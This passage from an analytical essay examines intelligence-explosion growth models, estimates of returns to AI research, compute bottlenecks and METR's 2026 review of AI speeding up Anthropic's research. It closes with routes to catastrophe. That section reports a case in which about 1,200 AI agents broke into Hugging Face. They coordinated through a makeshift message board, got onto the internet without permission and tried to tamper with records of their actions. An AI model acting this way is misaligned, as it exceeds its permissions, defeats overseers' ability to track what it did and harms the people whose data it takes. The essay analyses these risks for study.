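L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. λ reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, the same researchers achieve the same percentage improvement every year. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

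If AI did all the research, labour would be the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Putting L = C·A into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If nobody adds any chips, δC^λ is a constant, k, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

The growth exponent p rises with λ, because each improvement adds AI researchers, and falls with β, because each improvement uses up an easy idea. If λ is larger than β, p is above 1 and the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

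Researchers usually report the returns parameter, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If each doubling of efficiency takes one and a half times as much research as the last, r is about 1.7. If each takes three times as much, r is about 0.6. The parameter r is above 1 exactly when p is, but the two values generally differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 2 and p is 1.5. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) instead uses "r" for the exponent p.

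Small differences in p eventually produce large differences in A. The table shows the solution of dA/dt = A^p, starting from A = 1, with time in years.

| Year | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is 1.1, A passes every finite level before year ten, which Ord calls singular growth. After one year, though, the values in the three columns are so close that they would be hard to tell apart with rough measurements.

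Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Such a model can fit well for a while and then fail, just as exponential growth describes a rabbit population until the grass runs short.

### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and if r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even in the slower case, efficiency rises about thirtyfold in the first year. So if r is below 1, progress will slow down, but it could still be very fast at first.

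Nobody has yet seen AI do all the research, so estimates of r come from the history of human research. The basic method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, the typical algorithm for large problems improved by about 28 per cent a year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. This gives an r of 4, though Eth and Davidson warn that this figure is especially doubtful.

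Ege Erdil and his co-authors at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made more careful estimates. Their central figures were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of planning under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. The figure for image recognition ranged from 0.8 to 2.4, not counting any error from using the number of researchers in the field to measure research effort.

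Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. They think r could be up to twice as high if improvements made after a model's main training are included, and perhaps twice as high again if new abilities are counted as well as lower costs. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. But some of this past progress may have depended on the rapid growth in researchers' computing power at the time, so Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed number of chips. These adjustments rest largely on judgement and are big enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

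Other estimates leave the same doubt. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which fall between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It also finds accelerating progress plausible, but stresses that the true values could be above or below 1 and that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

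In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put r at about 1. They estimate that AI training efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, counting both staff and computing power for experiments as research effort. But the estimates of efficiency growth they list vary widely. One study found that efficiency at the leading companies grew only 2.5-fold a year, which would give an r of about 0.8 in the same calculation, and another found tenfold growth, which would give about 2.1.

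All these figures describe software alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two further kinds of feedback. Progress in one area of research can help another, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and a richer economy can pay for more research. These loops could make growth explosive even if the software loop were too weak on its own. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They describe the simulation as simple and calibrated it to recent trends in AI progress, so the six-year figure depends on those trends remaining a good guide.

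### How long each round takes

In a continuous equation like Jones's, every improvement speeds up research immediately. But a real laboratory has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he argues that it largely determines whether singular growth is possible.

Suppose round n takes a time T_n and raises ability by an amount ΔA_n. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

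T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … has no limit

If the times the rounds take add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains have a finite sum. If the times have a finite sum, infinitely many rounds fit before a certain date, and ability passes every level as long as the gains add up without limit.

However large the gains, a system can't reach infinite ability in a finite time if its rounds of improvement don't get shorter. A system that starts with an ability of 2 and squares it every three months reaches 65,536 after a year and about 10⁷⁷ after two, but its ability is finite on every date. A system that gains only one point per round would reach infinity in two years if its rounds took a year, six months, three months and so on. Shrinking towards zero isn't always enough, because rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year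 and so on get as short as you like, but their total time has no limit.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of singular growth in 1985, with the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's later one. In Solomonoff's example, computer speeds double after two years, then after one year, six months, three months and so on, so there is a singularity at the end of year four.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings happen on schedule. The fifth should take six weeks but takes three months, and it finishes at the end of year four, when speed is only 32 times what it was at the start. The minimum prevents a singularity, but speed still doubles four times a year from then on. Each year therefore brings a 16-fold increase, which would have taken eight years at the original pace.

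Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that each improvement takes. Developing a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Eth and Davidson had already argued that training runs needn't stay long. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could use part of the gain to make each run a third as long and the rest to train a more powerful model. If runs kept getting shorter, their length could eventually approach zero.

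Ord is probably right that this can't go on forever, since building and testing a new system must take some time. But his theorem doesn't establish that minimum. If each doubling took at least a day, growth would never be singular, yet efficiency could still double 30 times in a month. Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even at a steady ten times its present speed.

### Ability has no natural scale

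The equations treat A as a number, but there is no agreed way to put a number on intelligence. Ord illustrates the problem with chess ratings. Steady gains in Elo points are exponential gains in the odds of winning, so for a program that gains 100 points a year, p is 0 if ability is measured in Elo points and 1 if it is measured by the odds of winning. Whether an AI system's ability is growing exponentially therefore depends on the scale as well as the system.

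Singular growth depends less on the choice of scale. If a quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord concludes that researchers looking for singular growth needn't choose between the two. The choice does matter if one of the scales has a maximum. If an AI system goes from one mistake in every ten tasks to one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, and these improvements come faster and faster, the average number of tasks between mistakes could become infinite by a certain date, but the share of tasks done correctly would only reach 100 per cent.

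METR's widely used "time horizon" has a similar weakness. It measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Ord argues that even an infinite horizon would only mean the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be bad at learning from experience, or at kinds of work the test leaves out.

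Measuring A by efficiency avoids much of this trouble, because a doubling then has a definite meaning, namely that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But Ord points out that the explosion being modelled is then in the amount of labour rather than in intelligence. He treats this as a lower limit on what might happen, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. That holds only if the extra labour is useful, though, and ten thousand mediocre mathematicians might never find a proof that one excellent mathematician would.

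### Work that AI can't speed up

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI does a share a of the work and does it s times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual pace. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does 90 per cent of the work at ten times human speed, the project goes about 5.3 times as fast. At a hundred times human speed, it goes about 9.2 times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, the project can't go more than ten times as fast, as in Thorstad's example of an algorithm with one slow tenth. If AI did 99 per cent of the work, the limit would be a hundred times.

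Making AI faster soon stops helping, but reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps raising the limit on how much AI can speed up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these two kinds of progress separately. A 1 per cent improvement in technology raises the research that AI can do with given computing power by η per cent and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ per cent. If μ is 1, each doubling of technology halves the human share, so the limit on the speed-up rises from 10 to 20 to 40. If μ is 0.1, technology must double ten times to halve the human share.

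Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. It may not, because the tasks left until last could be the hardest to automate, such as judging which research directions are worth years of work.

Bottlenecks can also occur within the software, such as when AI can improve only one of two processes that a training run needs. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates and then stalls. They expect AI to help most with the parts of a system that take few resources to test. Some of those parts have little room to improve, since software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its performance.

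Adding more AI researchers may not help as much as r suggests, either. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers the limits on doing research in parallel. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress only a thousand times as fast. Historical data come from periods when the number of researchers grew gradually, and duplication could be much worse if millions of AI researchers started work in the same year. If a project has ten steps, each depending on the last, a thousand extra researchers can't begin step ten any sooner, although researchers who think faster could.

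### Do the experiments need more computing power?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI provided unlimited labour but the number of chips stayed fixed, a shortage of experiments might slow progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to test this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by measuring how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research.

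Their model uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly companies change the mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a lack of computing power, for instance because careful researchers avoid wasteful experiments. If σ is below 1, labour becomes almost useless without more computing power. The model's conditions for an explosion with a fixed number of chips are below, where γ is the weight of computing power in research when σ is exactly 1.

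| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r > 1/(1 − γ), so r > 2 if labour and computing power count equally |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find over time (β is negative) |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because if it held, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per researcher. The simpler of their two models gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power are good substitutes. The other model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the most advanced models. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that labour can hardly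 replace experiments.

An invented example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. The company seems very willing to replace labour with computing power, and σ is 2. But suppose the most advanced models have also become a hundred times as large. The company is then running the same number of full-size experiments per researcher as before, though each costs ten times as much relative to wages. Since the higher price has not led it to run fewer experiments, σ is 0.

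We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company's computing power for research was always a third of what it used for training. They admit that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it keeps the number of full-size experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on work other than final training runs, which suggests a very different ratio. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power another way, their first estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value.

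A σ slightly below 1 would still allow a large burst of progress. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2 when σ is 0.5, and by at most 512 when σ is 0.9. Extra labour would achieve almost nothing only if σ were close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model.

The disagreement is about how large the experiments have to be. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They also argue that more efficient software reduces the computing power an experiment needs. But if developers use that efficiency to build more powerful models, and have to test new ideas on models that powerful, they can't run any more full-size experiments than before. Learning from models a thousandth of the size would let researchers run a thousand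 times as many experiments, but they would get that increase only once. To escape the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second model, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

### A threshold for today's AI

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these uncertainties into a condition that companies could check before AI does all the research. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips. In their model, this happens when

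r × (effect of ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on ability) > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. With r at about 1 and the last term at about 6.5, the middle term must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate, from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, that the figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, but has recently been rising. At 9 per cent, the whole product is about 0.6, too low for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

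The result depends heavily on r. If the efficiency of AI training has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so AI has already passed it. Passing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion, because the effects could weaken as the easiest improvements ran out. Ord suggests governments might also require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

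## Is AI speeding up its own development?

A few companies build the most capable AI models and use them internally before releasing them, so most of what the public knows about how fast the models are improving comes from those companies. In autumn 2026, METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, carried out an unusually detailed outside review of Anthropic's progress. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

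### How METR measured the pace

METR carried out its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, records of code written, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

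The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues also used. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. Brinsa reports that for models Anthropic never released, one of the most useful dates was the day most employees could start using them. Release dates alone would have left out several models that were already helping with research.

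METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on these tests in a year as in the previous two years.

The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

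Overall, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with the central estimate, but some disagreed.

The index is made up of well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check, and a model could improve twice as fast at those without improving twice as fast at choosing which research to do. METR lists this among the reasons it might be overestimating the speed-up, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. METR says it might also be underestimating the speed-up, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much models' practical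 effects were growing.

### Is AI the cause?

A company can also improve its models faster by using more chips. METR had figures for the computing power used in each area of training, and it is confident that faster growth in that computing power didn't cause the acceleration. Steady growth couldn't explain it either. If a company had always tripled its computing power every year, the effect would already be included in the earlier pace of improvement.

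Several other causes remain possible, such as more researchers or a run of good ideas. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but says the number is very uncertain. If that estimate is right and progress is running at twice the old pace, it would run at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

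Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), two of its reasons are that people answered with little effort and that a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. Suppose an engineer spends half her week writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI lets her write code 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting, she gets through her week's work only about 1.8 times as fast. When she estimates her speedup, she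 might also count work she would never have bothered to do by hand.

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up even their own work. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster on their own projects, but the tools had made them about 19 per cent slower. Those tools were much weaker than the ones Anthropic's staff now use, so the trial is weak evidence about today's speed-up, but it is a good reason to distrust the poll.

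Records of code give a less subjective measure but are still hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. In a simple model where output is a weighted product of code and everything else, and code has a weight of one third, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him and that only Claude had checked his mathematics. The assumption that the code is as good and as concise as before is weak, since an agent can easily write three lines where a person would have written one.

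### Why a doubling may need a tenfold gain

The staff's 12-fold gain and METR's doubling may be more consistent than they seem. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from a doubling to the gain in labour that would produce it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted report.

Cotra notes that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute 5 points to a yearly gain of 10. If the total doubles to 20 while computing power still contributes 5, algorithms must contribute 15, three times as much as before. She allows for a range of two to three times.

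Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and there are no extra experiments, the work done by labour has to rise by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, which is four to nine times. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the total gain needed is roughly tenfold. She describes this as each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside, which no company could match by hiring ten times as many people.

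She calls the figure very uncertain, and its match with the polls does little to confirm it, because the polls are poor evidence and different assumptions about experiments would give a very different number. Her calculation still bears on the dispute about compute bottlenecks. If labour could hardly replace experiments, as in the second of Whitfill and Wu's models, even unlimited AI labour would have sped up Anthropic's research very little. METR's finding therefore counts somewhat against that model, unless AI also reduced the computing power that experiments need or Anthropic began to devote much more computing power to them.

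### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can check few of these steps. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and their agreement let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it, and some of its conclusions did.

Bot Mutiny says METR saw information it couldn't describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing. So the public can examine the test scores but has to take much of the explanation for them on trust. METR itself says people have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

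Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. The second concern is reasonable if faster progress is dangerous, but Anthropic also benefits from keeping the details from competitors, and outsiders can't tell why it removed each passage.

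METR was reasonably independent in other respects. It took no payment, although Anthropic provided its models for free for the work, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. The redacted evidence didn't settle the matter even for those who saw it. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers are unsure about it too.

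### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa compares this with the private version of the report that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

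METR examined this in a second publication of 5 November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and "less than double" is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, but it matters because Anthropic's rules attach consequences to a factor of two.

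Those rules are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Under the July 2026 version, AI counts as having "dramatically" accelerated progress if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already had. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below the threshold of 2, so its evidence can't establish that, but it makes the claim at least as credible as its denial.

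Public estimates of the speed-up had already been rising. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7x in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9x is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes newer, unreleased models.

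In May, METR reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's earlier report, from February, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research long before it could do all of it. By the autumn, METR believed that such a speed-up was probably happening.

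### What AI still can't do alone

METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon.

The companies' own measures of automation are consistent with this, though the companies designed them and only they can check them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work rated as led by Claude. In a September post on the blog Noahpinion, the technology writer Ramez Naam points out that Claude took part in more than 90 per cent of the tasks as a collaborator or leader, but completed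 none of them autonomously.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

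Naam looks at how OpenAI's models did without that help. They succeeded on 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time took around 15 minutes, and that length was about the same in July as the average for January to July. On METR's usual test tasks, he estimates from other scores that GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. Naam admits that the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable.

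Autonomous research requires many such tasks in a row. If each of ten steps succeeds 86 per cent of the time and a single failure ruins the project, the project succeeds only about 22 per cent of the time. Real agents can notice some mistakes and try again. A mistake is easy to notice when it crashes a program, but much harder when an experiment runs without errors but answers the wrong question.

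Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

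Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their paper's question differently. Still, the division between engineering and research judgement fits what METR found at Anthropic. It also helps explain how AI could double the pace of progress while completing hardly any important research alone. If people choose the experiments and AI carries them out quickly, people can choose many more.

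### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Several researchers had doubted the strength of the feedback before METR published its assessment. In a July 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback had about 60% of the strength needed for progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips. Naam, writing in September, thinks the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts it at 10% to 20% of the required strength if he and the paper mean the same thing by strength. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields where a machine can check every answer, such as formal mathematics, but thinks a general explosion would require a conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

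Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, made a similar case earlier in 2026 under the name "lossy self-improvement". He accepts that models have become central to building new models, but he expects friction to offset much of the gain, partly because many agents working at once tend to repeat each other's work.

METR's doubling doesn't refute these views as directly as one might think, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace. Suppose each point of progress makes research enough more productive to yield another half point, the half point yields a quarter, and so on:

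1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

Progress then settles at twice the pace that people and new chips would produce without the feedback. In general, feedback of strength f multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − f), as long as f is below 1 and the supply of people and chips keeps growing as before.

| Strength of feedback (f) | Long-run pace |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
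| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

METR's estimate is therefore quite compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues. It is harder to reconcile with Naam's, since feedback of 0.1 to 0.2 should eventually raise the pace by a quarter at most. Naam could still be right if most of the acceleration had another cause, or if it turns out to be temporary. But f rises if new models take over kinds of work that earlier ones couldn't do, so an estimate made in July may already be out of date.

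Experts disagreed about this before there was much to measure. Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025, for a study published in 2026. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. The interviews don't show whether the company researchers knew more about what was coming or were more inclined to believe in their own work.

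### A temporary speed-up or a compounding one?

If the pace of progress doubles over one year, three things could happen next. The doubling might come from a new tool that gives researchers a one-time boost, and progress would then slow again as the easy ideas ran out faster than before. The pace might instead settle at the new level, as it does when f is 0.5. Or each gain might lead to a larger one. The invented figures below show each case for an index that used to gain 5 points every six months.

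| Points gained | First six months | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary speed-up | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Lasting speed-up | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compounding speed-up | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 |

All three give 20 points in the first year, twice the old pace, but 11, 20 and 45 in the second. METR had only one year of data after October 2025, from a small number of models, and the estimate for the whole year already has a wide margin of error. It would take much more precise measurements to tell whether the 20 points came as 8 and then 12 or as 10 and then 10.

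The newer unreleased models continued the faster trend, which is some evidence against a purely temporary speed-up. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at the public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that harder to believe, but we can't tell from them whether the speed-up is merely lasting or compounding.

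Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect by default that progress will compound, because better models should speed up researchers more, and the researchers should then improve the models faster. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR concludes only that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in the current one.

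Cotra's argument most needs evidence for its claim that the gain in labour will keep growing quickly enough. By her own reasoning, the gain has to grow just to keep progress at twice the old pace, so progress would slow down again if researchers stayed ten times as productive. The Slack figures doubled in a few months, which would support her if the polls were reliable. The recent rise in some growth rates that METR mentions would also support her. Neither is strong enough evidence to justify extending the curve for a year.

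Better evidence could come from the time between generations of models, which Ord wants companies to report. The Indian Express describes three unreleased Anthropic models: one finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. If each had helped to build the next, each round of AI helping to build AI would already take a month or two, but the projects may have overlapped, and the dates alone don't show how much one model contributed to another.

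McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks. That analysis will cover only slightly more time than METR's. To see whether the speed-up compounds, someone will have to measure the pace again after several more models, including unreleased ones.

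## Is an explosion needed for a catastrophe?

Although many accounts of AI catastrophe rely on an intelligence explosion, several routes to catastrophe don't depend on one, and some don't need a superintelligence either. So evidence that the speed-up at Anthropic was only temporary doesn't show that we are safe.

### Intelligence and power

A superintelligence in a sealed room could design a factory but couldn't build one. Experiments take time no matter how intelligent the experimenter is, and a plan that needs other people fails if they refuse to help. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reject the idea that advanced intelligence leads directly to extinction. They argue that a system's effects also depend on what it is allowed to do, who uses it and what safeguards are in place.

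The usual reply is that developers connect AI systems to the outside world. A system with internet access can break into computers, move money and hire people. A freelancer who assembles equipment for an online client may never learn that the client is an AI system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no bodies and weren't superintelligent. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 of them to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They obtained private data, but that is far short of controlling a factory or an army.

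Software can also make up in numbers what it lacks in reach. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). In one test of research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that allowed up to eight hours, so

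10¹³ / 500,000 = 20 million researchers

Chan and colleagues say the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. The estimate is a better guide to how much thinking AI could do than to how much power it would have.

A system can be intelligent without having power, but that protects us only as long as people don't give it power, and they may. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear weapons automatically if an attack killed its leaders, even though the system wasn't intelligent at all.

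### Dangerous knowledge made cheap

An AI with no power of its own could also cause a catastrophe by giving power to people. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90 per cent of humanity. He adapts the idea from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which also covers expensive, difficult technologies. Nobody knows of such a recipe yet. One candidate is a virus engineered to be as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Another is mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the usual molecules and which some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise.

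Some people would use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, according to the historian Charles Townshend, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would supply the competence such groups have lacked.

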